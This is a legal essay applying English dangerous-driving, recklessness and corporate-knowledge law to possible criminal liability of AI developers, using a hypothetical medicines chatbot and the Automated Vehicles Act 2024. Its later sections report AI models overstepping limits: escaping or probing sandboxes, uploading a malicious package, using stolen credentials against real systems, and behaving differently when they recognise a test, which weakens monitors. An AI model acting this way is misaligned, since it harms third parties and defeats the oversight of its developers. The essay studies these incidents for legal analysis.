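*The Road Traffic Act 1988 (Police Driving* (2025), the Home Office's response to a consultation on updating the training rules, describes the new comparison as fairer to officers. But a specialist standard can be more demanding than an ordinary one. The Federation tells officers that departing from their national training standards could now be a criminal offence as well as a breach of policy.

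The police standard works because Parliament could refer to a fixed set of courses. AI developers have no equivalent compulsory training, so a court applying a "competent and careful developer" standard would need other evidence of what such a developer knows and does.

### Recklessness

The knowledge clause and recklessness both depend on what the accused knew. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, while the clause requires only awareness of the facts that create it.

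The modern definition of recklessness comes from a 2003 criminal damage case in the House of Lords, then the highest court. Two boys, aged 11 and 12 according to the Law Gazette, set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left them under a wheelie bin, assuming they would burn out. The fire spread and caused more than £1 million of damage. According to the case summary *R v G & R*, the Lords quashed the boys' convictions and held that a person is reckless about a result only if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable to take that risk in the circumstances known to him. As the High Court of Australia later noted, the Lords also thought it wrong to judge whether a risk was obvious without allowing for a defendant's youth or limited mental capacity.

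The definition of recklessness is also partly objective, since the court decides whether taking the risk was unreasonable. But the court reaches that question only if the accused saw the risk. Someone who knows all the relevant facts but stupidly fails to see the danger is not reckless, though he can be guilty under the driving test because a competent driver would have seen it.

An older lorry case shows how the driver's knowledge could affect a verdict. Commercial Motor reported the prosecution of a driver, Crossman, under the earlier law of reckless driving. He had collected a trailer carrying a three-to-five-tonne machine. The man who loaded the machine warned him that it was unsafe and needed chaining down. Crossman replied that it was "as safe as houses" and that he was only going round the corner to his depot, where he would chain it. The lorry went over some potholes, and the machine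 fell off and killed a pedestrian.

The Lord Chief Justice concluded that Crossman must have foreseen a high risk that the load would fall. Under the 2003 definition, a jury that believed he thought the load was safe would have to acquit him of recklessness. Under the present driving test, his opinion would not matter. The jury would ask whether the danger was obvious to a competent driver who knew, as Crossman did, that a machine weighing several tonnes was standing unchained on the trailer.

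### Wilful blindness

A driver might try to avoid the knowledge clause by making sure not to find out about a fault, but the law on wilful blindness limits this tactic. In *Regina v Griffiths* (1974), a case about stolen goods, the Court of Appeal approved a direction that if the defendant had deliberately closed his eyes to the circumstances, jurors could find that he knew or believed the goods were stolen. In such cases the defendant must have suspected the truth himself, even if a reasonable buyer would have asked questions.

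*Regina v Roberts and George*, the case of the lost lorry wheel, applied the same idea to dangerous driving. The published summary describes knowledge as including what a person "ought to" know, but also states that negligence is not enough. Taken literally, these statements conflict, because a negligent person is often someone who failed to discover what he ought to have known. The narrower reading, which counts wilful blindness as knowledge but not carelessness, fits both *Griffiths* and the court's decision to quash the convictions. Commercial Motor's *Unfortunate summing up* (1996) reported the appeal judge's concern that the trial judge's reference to negligence had left jurors thinking that the lorry's owner ran a sloppy operation, but an owner can do that without suspecting that a wheel is about to come off.

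Suppose a mechanic tells the owner of the corroded car that something looks badly wrong underneath. The owner suspects serious rust and refuses an inspection so that nobody can confirm it. A jury could treat him as knowing about the rust, but not if he had suspected nothing and simply forgotten to book a service.

Scholars disagree about whether a wilfully blind person knows the fact or the law only treats him as knowing it. *Knowledge by Any Other Name* reviews a book by the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch whose subtitle expresses the second view. This matters for drafting because section 2A(3) mentions only "knowledge". A new statute could avoid the problem by stating that deliberately refusing to check a suspected fact counts as knowing it.

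The table compares what the prosecution must prove about the accused's state of mind in each situation.

| Situation | What the accused must have known or suspected | Would an honest belief that it was safe be a defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous driving, where a competent driver would notice the fault | Nothing | No |
| Dangerous driving, where the fault is hidden | The fault itself | No |
| Dangerous driving, where the accused was wilfully blind to a hidden fault | The accused suspected the fault and deliberately did not check | No |
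| Recklessness | The risk of harm, which it must also have been unreasonable to take | Yes, if the accused saw no risk |

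## Makers and users of a dangerous machine

Parliament wrote the dangerous-driving test for people who use machines, but an AI developer is closer to a manufacturer. The test does not cover danger that comes purely from a vehicle's design. It may also not be met when an employer knows about a fault and the driver does not.

### The tractor with spikes

*Marchant* is the leading case on dangers that come from design. Thomas Marchant drove a tractor for Edward Muntz, a Warwickshire farmer. The tractor had a grab on the front for lifting round bales, with six forward-pointing spikes, each a metre long. On 15 August 2000 Marchant stopped on a country road, waiting to turn into a farm entrance that a van was blocking. A motorcyclist wearing a visor darker than the law allows came round a bend, possibly at 80 mph, hit one of the spikes and died.

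A jury convicted Marchant of causing death by dangerous driving and Muntz of procuring that offence, meaning bringing it about. Each received a suspended prison sentence and a fine. The prosecution had argued either that the tractor was sticking out into the opposite lane or that it was too dangerous to drive on a road at all. Muntz was not there and had no control over the tractor's position, so the jury must have accepted that the machine itself was too dangerous.

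The spikes had no guard, and the upper part of the grab did not close over them. The driver could not see properly with the grab raised. Newer machines had safer designs, but neither man had designed this one. Muntz had bought it from a reputable dealer, an inspector checked it every year for his insurers, and Marchant was carrying the grab in the position the manufacturer recommended.

The government had also authorised tractors of this type with such attachments for use on the road. The authorisation exempted their users from section 40A, the lesser offence of using a vehicle in a dangerous condition, and the defence argued that it should protect them from the more serious charge too. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Section 40A covers latent dangers, so it made sense to exempt users of approved vehicles, but Parliament had not extended the exemption to dangers that would be obvious to a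 competent driver. The court added that the trial judge should have told the jury that the authorisation was relevant to whether the danger was obvious. The judge had said only that it was no defence, which might have led jurors to ignore it.

The appeal succeeded because of the words "current state". Section 40A refers to a vehicle's "condition", and an earlier case had held that the same word in a set of vehicle regulations included the way the vehicle was made. The court found the point difficult, but concluded that Parliament had used a different phrase for the more serious offence because it meant a state different from the manufactured one. A vehicle's current state can therefore be dangerous because of poor maintenance or an alteration, but not because of its original design. The court quashed both convictions and said that any prosecution over the design should have been "against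 the manufacturers, not against those who were blameless".

This is fair to users, and would be equally fair to a clinic that ran an AI system exactly as the developer supplied it. But a statute for AI developers that copied the phrase "current state" would not cover the fault in the medicines chatbot. The chatbot omitted warnings before anyone outside the firm had used it, so the fault was part of its manufactured state. To cover it, the statute would have to refer to the system as the developer released it. The phrase "current state" would suit a case against a deployer that had changed the system, for example by fine-tuning it badly or switching off a safety filter.

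The court did not name an offence for which the manufacturers could have stood trial. Dangerous driving would not apply, because a manufacturer does not drive the vehicles it sells. But road traffic law has some narrower offences for suppliers. Section 76 of the Road Traffic Act covers the fitting and supply of defective or unsuitable vehicle parts, and since 1 January 2026 "parts" has generally included software.

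### When the employer knows and the driver does not

Noel Loukes was responsible for maintaining the eight lorries of a Sheffield haulage firm. Part of one lorry's propeller shaft, which carries power to the wheels, came off on a motorway, bounced across it and killed the driver of an oncoming car. According to Commercial Motor's *Haulier convicted for driver's crash* (1994), the nut holding the shaft had come undone because it had no split pin to lock it in place. The lorry's regular driver had reported a noise from the back on each of the two days before the accident. Loukes admitted this, and said the firm was on a rush job and needed every vehicle.

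The driver, Ronnie Kennedy, was acquitted at trial, but Loukes was convicted of procuring Kennedy to cause death by dangerous driving. The Court of Appeal later quashed Loukes's conviction.

Procuring is a form of secondary liability, in which one person is guilty because of their part in an offence that someone else, the principal, commits. LCCSA's *R v Ronald Philip Hennessey* (1998), a note on a later driving case, records that the jury had to be satisfied of the principal's guilt, and of the basis for it, before reaching a verdict on the secondary party. In *Loukes* the principal was the driver. Dangerous driving requires a danger that would be obvious to a competent driver, and the missing pin would not have been obvious to one. In law, therefore, the driver had not driven dangerously, so Loukes could not have procured the offence.

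The older law of reckless driving had produced the opposite result in *R v Millward* (1994). According to LawTeacher's *R v Millward* (2018), an employer told his employee to take a tractor and trailer onto the road with a badly maintained tow hitch. The trailer came loose, hit a car and killed a passenger. According to PastPaperHero's *R v Millward*, the employee was not convicted because there was too little evidence that he knew the vehicle was unsafe. The Court of Appeal still upheld the employer's conviction. Recklessness was a state of mind, separate from the act of driving the unsafe vehicle. The employee had done the prohibited act (the *actus reus*) without the guilty mind, while the employer had procured that act and knew of the danger himself.

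Parliament adopted the objective test partly to make bad drivers easier to convict. *Loukes* shows that the test also made it harder to convict an employer who knowingly sends out an unsafe lorry with an unsuspecting driver.

Taylor (2009), in *Complicity, legal scholarship and the law of unintended consequences*, thinks the court in *Loukes* mistakenly treated dangerous driving as an absolute offence, one with no fault element, because the prosecution need not prove what the driver was thinking. Taylor argues that the offence does require fault, but of an objective kind, much like negligence. On this view, the prohibited act could be driving a vehicle that is in fact dangerous, and the obviousness of the danger would be the fault element. Kennedy would then have done the act without the fault, like the employee in *Millward*, and Loukes could have been guilty of procuring it. That result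 would be more sensible, but this reading is hard to reconcile with section 2A, which makes obviousness part of the definition of dangerous driving.

The knowledge clause might be another way round the problem. It refers to circumstances known to "the accused", not "the driver". At an employer's trial, the employer is an accused. If his knowledge counted, the jury could ask what would have been obvious to a competent driver who knew what the employer knew. But the same journey would then be dangerous driving at the employer's trial and not at the driver's, and the outcome in *Loukes* does not support this reading.

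Prosecutors could also argue that the driver was an "innocent agent". Under that doctrine, someone who sends a bomb by an unsuspecting courier is guilty as if they had delivered it themselves. The doctrine works less well for driving offences, because it is artificial to say that an employer in an office was driving the lorry. The Law Commission's *Participating in Crime* (2007) listed innocent agency among the problems with the law of secondary liability.

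In the case of the lost lorry wheel, the owner, Roberts, and the driver, George, had each received 18 months in prison, MacKenzie (1996) reported in *Right to appeal is granted following fatal wheel loss*. Neither man was shown to have known of the fault. George inspected the lorry once a week and had done so the afternoon before the accident. The appeal court considered this system of inspection wholly reasonable, Commercial Motor reported.

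An employer can commit the section 40A offence directly, without secondary liability, because it applies to anyone who "causes or permits another to use" the vehicle, even if the danger is hidden. Parliament could have written the dangerous-driving offence the same way, but it reserved that wording for the less serious charge.

### Developers who know and deployers who do not

Suppose a pharmacy chain, rather than the firm that built the medicines chatbot, offered it to the public. The pharmacy would be the user of the machine, like Kennedy, and the developer would be like an employer who knew about the fault, because the developer has its private test result, which the pharmacy has never seen.

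If Parliament copied the driving offence and applied it to whoever operates the system, the pharmacy would probably be innocent, because the danger would not be obvious to a competent pharmacy without the result. The developer could then be guilty only of procuring the pharmacy's offence. If the pharmacy had committed no offence, the developer would escape liability even though it knew about the hazard.

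Such a rule would also make it legally safer for a developer to hide a danger than to disclose it. If the developer told the pharmacy about the missing warnings and the pharmacy went ahead anyway, the pharmacy might commit the offence and the developer might be guilty of assisting it. Neither would be guilty if the developer kept the result to itself.

The remedy is to make releasing the system a separate offence, with the developer as the principal. A court would then ask what would have been obvious to a competent developer who knew the test result, and the pharmacy's ignorance would not matter. The problem arises only in criminal law. In negligence, a developer can owe the injured person a duty of its own, so the claimant does not have to show that the deployer did anything wrong.

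Deployers would still have responsibilities. Ormerod and Laird explain that an employed driver generally need only follow his employer's apparently reasonable instructions, but that the law may expect more of a professional driver than of a private motorist. By analogy, a small shop could usually rely on the developer's instructions, while a pharmacy chain with its own clinical staff might have to test how the chatbot handled common drug combinations.

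The comparison with a manufacturer also has limits. A tractor maker gives up control of each machine it sells, but many AI developers run their models on their own servers and can change them or withdraw customers' access at any time. These developers resemble the haulage boss who decides each morning whether a lorry goes out, and an offence of "causing or permitting" the use of a dangerous system would fit them well. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is much closer to the tractor maker.

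### How the Automated Vehicles Act divides responsibility

Parliament has already decided who should be responsible when software does the driving. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, and moves much of the responsibility from the person in the driving seat to the company behind the vehicle.

The person in the seat becomes the "user-in-charge", someone who could take control but is not doing so while the vehicle drives itself. Users-in-charge do not commit offences arising from the way the vehicle drives, such as running a red light. This immunity ends if the vehicle signals them to take over and the time allowed runs out. It does not apply if they deliberately tamper with the equipment so that the vehicle drives itself somewhere it is not authorised to.

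Users remain responsible for taking out a vehicle that is plainly unsafe. The Act makes it an offence to use an automated vehicle if, when the self-driving feature was switched on, it would have been obvious to a "competent and careful user" that the vehicle's current state made using it dangerous. The knowledge clause applies here too, for example to a user who knows that a sensor is broken. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if someone dies. If the courts read "current state" as they did in *Marchant*, users will not be responsible for the vehicle's original design.

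Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. The company must be reputable and financially sound. If a vehicle travels with nobody ready to take control, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey. The company corresponds roughly to an AI developer, and the operator to a deployer. If the company breaches its requirements or the vehicle breaks traffic law, the government can order changes, impose financial penalties, require compensation for road users, or suspend the authorisation.

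The Act does not apply the hybrid standard to the company. It treats a vehicle as having broken traffic law if a person in control would have committed an offence by doing what the vehicle did, assuming that nothing can be proved about that person's state of mind. Nobody could then show that this imagined person knew of a hidden fault, so the knowledge clause would apparently have no effect.

### A safety level based on human drivers

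Under the Act, the government must publish safety principles designed to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The wording resembles the dangerous-driving test, which uses a competent and careful driver to help the jury decide how badly a person behaved. The Act instead uses careful and competent drivers to set the level of safety that a machine must reach. Whether a vehicle reaches that level does not establish how careful the company was in building it.

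The Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that earlier responses produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. People in public workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, though they could readily describe how such a driver behaves. The department therefore proposes to assess vehicles by behaviours such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. It says that this standard is higher than the average driver's, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

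A similar comparison could work for the medicines chatbot. A regulator could measure how often careful and competent pharmacists fail to warn about the same drug combinations, and require the chatbot to do at least as well. If pharmacists missed one warning in 1,000, a failure rate of one in 50 would be clearly unacceptable. The comparison is harder for a general-purpose model, which may write software, summarise contracts and discuss medical symptoms, because no single human occupation provides a standard for all of those tasks.

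### Offences of hiding safety information

Section 24 of the Act makes it an offence for a company that runs or wants to run automated vehicles under the scheme to give the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to withhold such information when required to provide it. Information is relevant if it would affect a "reasonable observer's" assessment of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The prosecution need not prove that the company knew the information was false, but the company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

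Anyone who destroys, alters or suppresses required safety information, intending to keep accurate information from the government, also commits an offence. This could apply to the company and to an engineer who deletes a bad test result. All these offences carry up to five years in prison.

Under section 25, the maximum sentence rises to 14 years if someone is killed or seriously injured. The prosecution must show that proper disclosure would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and that an incident of that kind then caused the death or injury. It does not have to prove that the government would have kept the vehicle off the road. The accused can avoid conviction by proving that the concealment no longer significantly affected the risk when the incident occurred.

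Because a company cannot go to prison, the Act also makes individuals responsible. The government can require a company to nominate a person responsible for the information it supplies. Under section 26, if the company gives false information or withholds what it must provide, that person commits the offence too, unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent it. A senior manager who consents to or connives in the company's offence is also guilty.

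Neither these information offences nor the immunity for users-in-charge was in force in mid-June 2026. In late July, the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reported that much of the Act still depended on further regulations, although a permit scheme for self-driving taxis and buses had begun in May. Under its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*, the government aims to put the Act into effect in 2027. No court has therefore been able to interpret the offences.

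### A better model for private test results?

Suppose Britain had a similar scheme for medicines chatbots, and the regulator required developers to report how often their systems omitted warnings. If the firm left out its test result, it would be enough for a prosecutor to prove that a 2% failure rate would affect a reasonable observer's view of the chatbot's safety, as it surely would. The prosecutor would not need to prove that releasing the chatbot was obviously dangerous. The firm could not rely on the pharmacy's ignorance either, because withholding the result would be the firm's own offence.

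This approach also avoids much of the difficulty with statistical dangers. Section 25 uses the word "obvious" only to define a dangerous incident as one "of a sort that carries an obvious risk of serious injury". For the chatbot, the question would be whether failing to warn someone about that drug combination carries such a risk. If the combination can be fatal, it probably does, however rarely the chatbot makes the mistake.

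The Automated Vehicles Act is a better model than the driving offence for dealing with hidden test results, but only where a regulator has the power to demand them. Section 24 does not punish a company for withholding information that no rule or official notice required it to disclose. Britain has no disclosure scheme of this kind for chatbots or general-purpose models, and copying the Act's offences without one would achieve little. The scheme's requirements would also have to be broad enough to cover hazards that the regulator had not thought to ask about.

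The information offences also punish concealment, not the release of a dangerous product. If the firm reported its 40 failures and the regulator approved the chatbot anyway, the firm would have committed neither offence. That is defensible, because an informed public body made the decision, and *Marchant* suggests that a jury should at least hear about official approval. But a developer might disclose a serious fault and then release the system without needing anyone's approval. An offence based on the driving test could apply to that developer, because disclosing the fault would not make the danger less obvious.

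## What a developer knows when it holds a test result

For a driver, the "circumstances" in the knowledge clause are usually physical facts, such as a weak brake or an unchained load. A developer's knowledge is less direct. When the firm released its medicines chatbot, nobody there had seen it harm a patient. The staff had only their test result and had to work out what it meant for the public.

### The result, the hazard and the opinion

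A prosecutor could describe the firm's state of mind in three ways. The staff knew that a test had produced 40 failures in 2,000 conversations. They may have known of a hazard, namely that the chatbot would regularly fail to warn members of the public. They may also have had an opinion on whether releasing it was dangerous.

Under *Collins*, the clause would leave out the opinion. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published such an opinion in its technical report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developers did not intend) as "low rather than very low", having become less certain after several incidents in cybersecurity tests. A court would treat the imagined developer as knowing about the incidents but would ignore the rating. The same rule would limit prosecutors, because an engineer's email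 calling a chatbot too dangerous to release is also an opinion, although it would be good evidence that the engineer had seen the figures.

It is harder to prove that the firm knew of the hazard itself, because a person cannot know something without believing it. If the staff looked at the 40 failures and decided that their test prompts were unrealistic, they did not believe that the public was at risk, so they did not know it. A clause that covered only known hazards would therefore protect a developer that sincerely but foolishly dismissed its own evidence. The North review aimed to close a very similar gap in the law of recklessness.

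The clause is better read as covering the test result itself. The staff can hardly deny knowing the result, and the court can then ask what a competent developer with the same result would have realised. If the owner of the corroded car reads a mechanic's report of severe rust and decides that the mechanic is a crook, he may not know that the car is rusty, but he knows what the mechanic reported. A competent driver who had read the report would have the car checked before using it.

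A defendant could reply that a result is only evidence about the chatbot, whereas a "circumstance" must be a fact about the chatbot or its surroundings. *Marison* gives prosecutors some help, because the diabetic driver knew only of a risk, but *Webster* weakened that case. A new statute could remove the doubt by naming test results. It should also cover how the firm obtained the result, including the prompts, the number of conversations and the definition of a failure. A competent developer would want those details before drawing any conclusion, and some of them may favour the defence.

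The prosecution would still have to prove that the hazard existed and that the firm knew the test result, but not that the firm knew of the hazard. If a faulty scoring program had produced all 40 failures and the chatbot had in fact given every warning, releasing it would not have been dangerous in that respect, and so could not have been obviously dangerous.

Anthropic's choice of the final version of Claude Mythos 5 shows why the distinction matters. Anthropic explained in September 2026 that it had trained two versions. The first was trained on exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible instead of working around the obstacle. The second was trained without those exercises and was also discouraged from asking unnecessary questions. In tests before release, the second version behaved slightly worse, but the difference was no larger than those the company had seen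 between earlier training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company chose it. Anthropic later discovered that Mythos 5 had attacked real computer systems during a cybersecurity test. The company now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably made the model worse.

When it made that choice, the company knew about the slightly worse score and the normal variation. It did not know that the second version had a serious problem, and it considered the difference acceptable. Under the knowledge clause, the imagined developer would know both facts. That developer might well have dismissed the difference as chance too, in which case the danger was not obvious. Facts that a company learns after a release cannot make the release an offence, but they could count against a later decision to keep the model available.

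### How precise is a 2% failure rate?

The chatbot failed in 2% of the test conversations, but another 2,000 conversations of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. The calculation starts with the standard error, which measures how much a result tends to vary by chance:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.02 × 0.98/2,000) ≈ 0.0031

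Here *p* is the observed failure rate and *n* is the number of conversations. The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate, from about 1.4% to 2.6%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate when failures are rare, gives 1.5% to 2.7%. If testers repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

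At 50,000 conversations a month, that range means about 750 to 1,350 missing warnings. The firm could not plausibly claim that the 40 failures were bad luck and the true rate was close to zero.

Small tests leave much more doubt about how often a model misbehaves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35% by the Wilson method. Even so, the nine runs prove that the model can behave this way, which may matter more than the exact rate when the potential harm is grave.

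Jurors could easily confuse a 95% interval with the criminal standard of proof. The interval describes only the chance variation in a sample. It does not show that the developer is 95% likely to be guilty, or that the test measured the right thing.

The calculation also assumes that each conversation is an independent trial, which may be untrue. If the 2,000 conversations covered 50 pairs of drugs, 40 times each, all 40 failures might concern the same pair. The chatbot would then have failed in every conversation about that pair and in no others. The average would still be 2%, but a competent developer who looked at the individual failures would see a definite fault, and the danger to people taking those two drugs would be much easier to call obvious. The knowledge clause should therefore cover the detailed results as well as the average, if someone at the firm had seen them.

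### Recent results from Anthropic

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its own models. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes one that the company now runs before it deploys a new Claude model. It tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using software. An agent often works in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. The testers weaken the sandbox, place something useful outside it and give the agent a routine task.

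The test uses 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never tell or authorise the agent to leave the sandbox. A secure outer sandbox protects real systems. Mythos 5 used outside resources without a reasonable justification in 25.8% of cases, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7%. The rate was between 0.6% and 1.6% for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2.

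Those newer models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of cases. The much lower figures count only cases where the models used what they found there without justification. A prosecutor could therefore truthfully put the failure rate at about a quarter, and the defence at about 1%. The court would need to know which behaviour created the danger. The chatbot firm could face a similar dispute over whether a vague warning, or one that came after the dose, counted as a warning.

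Anthropic's September assessment covered four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

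The company then built simulated versions of these situations. One was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model had to find a hidden piece of data, but the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Testers recorded whether the model did anything severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. Other tasks were ordinary software work that the model could not finish without probing or breaking its sandbox. The table gives the results for five of the eight models.

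| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The capture-the-flag figures come from 150 runs, too few to establish a difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The gap between either of them and Mythos 5 is far too large to be chance. The order of the models also depends on the task. Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully in a third of the capture-the-flag runs but never tried to leave the sandbox in the software tasks, so a court that saw only one of these results could misjudge the model.

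### From a test to ordinary use

Neither column gives the probability of harm when an ordinary customer uses the model. Anthropic used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in the table are probably higher than a fixed set of tasks would produce. The company also does not know how often real users create the conditions that led to the harmful actions, such as an impossible task with unclear permissions.

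Small changes in those conditions can greatly change a model's behaviour. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise. Anthropic replayed parts of that session, and the model took some action against the real company's system in about 69% of replays. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. An explicit instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model had already identified it as real.

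The chatbot firm's test is better evidence of ordinary risk, since it resembles what users do and nobody was trying to trick the chatbot. But the prompts could still be unrepresentative. Staff who know pharmacology will probably spell drug names correctly and mention both drugs in one message. A patient might use a brand name, or mention the second drug 20 messages after the first. The true failure rate could then be well above 2.7%, and more testing with the original prompts would not reveal it.

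A test can also miss a hazard because the testers do not try hard enough, or in the right way, to bring it out. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks "did not warn us" of misbehaviour as serious as that in the incidents. It had never given a model a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Automated scoring can also miss misbehaviour. One of the company's monitors would have flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the surroundings as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. UK AISI describes its counts of cheating by models as lower-bound estimates because its automated monitor may miss cases.

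A clean test should count in a developer's favour, but its value as a defence is limited because a competent developer would know how much such tests can miss. A bad result is usually more informative than a good one, since forty missing warnings prove that the chatbot can omit them, while 2,000 correct answers would not prove that it never does.

The system on sale may also differ from the one the firm tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and passes blocked cybersecurity requests to an older model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). A test of the underlying model could badly overstate what the public can do with Fable. 杨 reports that, in the Siren test, instructions describing the sandbox and its rules reduced attempts to reach outside it by 68%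 to 96%. A developer that had added such a protection could ask the court to take it into account.

Further training can make a model behave worse. When Anthropic tested its standard Claude models, none of them attacked a simulated version of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained on tasks that encourage cheating attacked it in 38% of runs. If a deployer fine-tunes a model it bought from someone else, the developer's old result may no longer describe the system that injured the claimant, and the deployer may be the only company able to run a new test.

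### Models that recognise a test

Models can often detect that they are being tested, and some then behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the AI policy institute IAPS, reports UK AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic used tools to examine Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found signs in 43% of the audit transcripts that awareness of being tested had influenced a significant choice, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

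A model that recognises a test may be more or less careful than it would be in real use. A medicines chatbot might be unusually careful in the test, then omit more warnings with real users. Mythos 5 seems to have been less careful. In every capture-the-flag run in which it took a severely harmful action, it treated the situation as fake in some respect in its written reasoning. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the 82% figure to the real world, particularly as the model was right that it was in a simulation.

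A defendant could use this to dismiss almost any bad result by arguing that the model misbehaved only because it knew that nothing was at stake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, give good reason to resist this argument. They recreated the UK AISI incident and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that wrongly concludes that real people are simulated is dangerous because it may harm them.

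A court could therefore rely on an evaluation more confidently as evidence of what the developer knew than of how often the system would fail in use. The document records the result, its date and who received it. To show from that result that the danger was obvious, the prosecution would usually need an expert to compare the test conditions with real ones. The chatbot firm's result would be stronger evidence than most, because even if the real failure rate were only a quarter of the test rate, the chatbot would still omit 250 warnings a month.

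Publishing a result also changes other developers' legal position, because it adds to what a competent developer could be expected to know. After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed incidents in July 2026, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". A competent developer of similar agents could now be expected to know that a model may leave a badly configured test environment. A prosecutor would not have to prove that the defendant had read about this risk, although the exact failure rate of the defendant's own model would still be private.

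### Whose knowledge counts as the company's?

A company has no mind of its own, so the law must decide which people's knowledge counts as the company's. Suppose the chatbot firm's safety team found the 40 failures but never reported them, and the head of product and the directors approved the release without hearing about them.

Under the traditional English rule, the law firm HSF Kramer notes, a company could be criminally liable only if someone representing its directing mind had committed an offence. The rule comes from *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass*, which the House of Lords decided in 1971. A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the reduced packs and charged a customer the full price. The shop's manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco argued in its defence that it had taken proper care and that the fault lay with "another person", the manager. The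 Lords agreed, because the manager ran one shop among hundreds and did not represent the company's "directing mind and will", meaning the board and the few senior people who act for it with real independence.

Under that rule, the chatbot firm would probably not count as knowing its own test result, because its safety team, like the shop manager in the Tesco case, is not the company's directing mind. The rule also favours large companies, whose directors are further from the testing. In a start-up with six employees, the founder might have run the 2,000 conversations herself, and her knowledge would probably count as the company's.

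The Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, took a more flexible approach in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission* (1995). Meridian's chief investment officer had used its money to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company. A statute required any investor that knew it held such a stake to disclose it, but Meridian's board did not know about the purchase. Lord Hoffmann held that a court should decide whose knowledge counts as the company's by looking at the purpose of the particular statute. Here it was the person who had authority to make the purchase. Otherwise a company could avoid its duty to disclose by having its board pay little attention to investments.

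That reasoning fits private test results well. If Parliament made it an offence to release an obviously dangerous AI system, and expressly counted what the developer knew, it would presumably want to count what the company's hazard-finding staff knew. A court could then attribute the safety team's knowledge to the firm. But *Meridian* does not guarantee this, because the investment officer in that case both bought the shares and knew about them, whereas in the chatbot firm one person knew the result and another approved the release.

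### The senior-manager rule

Parliament has recently made companies easier to convict. From 26 December 2023, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act made an organisation guilty of certain economic crimes if a senior manager committed them while acting within the scope of their authority. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the rule to all criminal offences. Under section 250, the manager's authority may be actual or apparent, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The extended rule applies to offences committed on or after 29 June 2026, according to Withers, another law firm. It is already in force and would apply to any new offence for AI developers unless Parliament provided otherwise.

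The definition of a senior manager is wide. Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a senior manager as anyone who plays a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or deciding how to manage them. The head of a safety team who can delay a release may well qualify, at least in a company whose main business is building models, but an engineer who only runs the tests would not.

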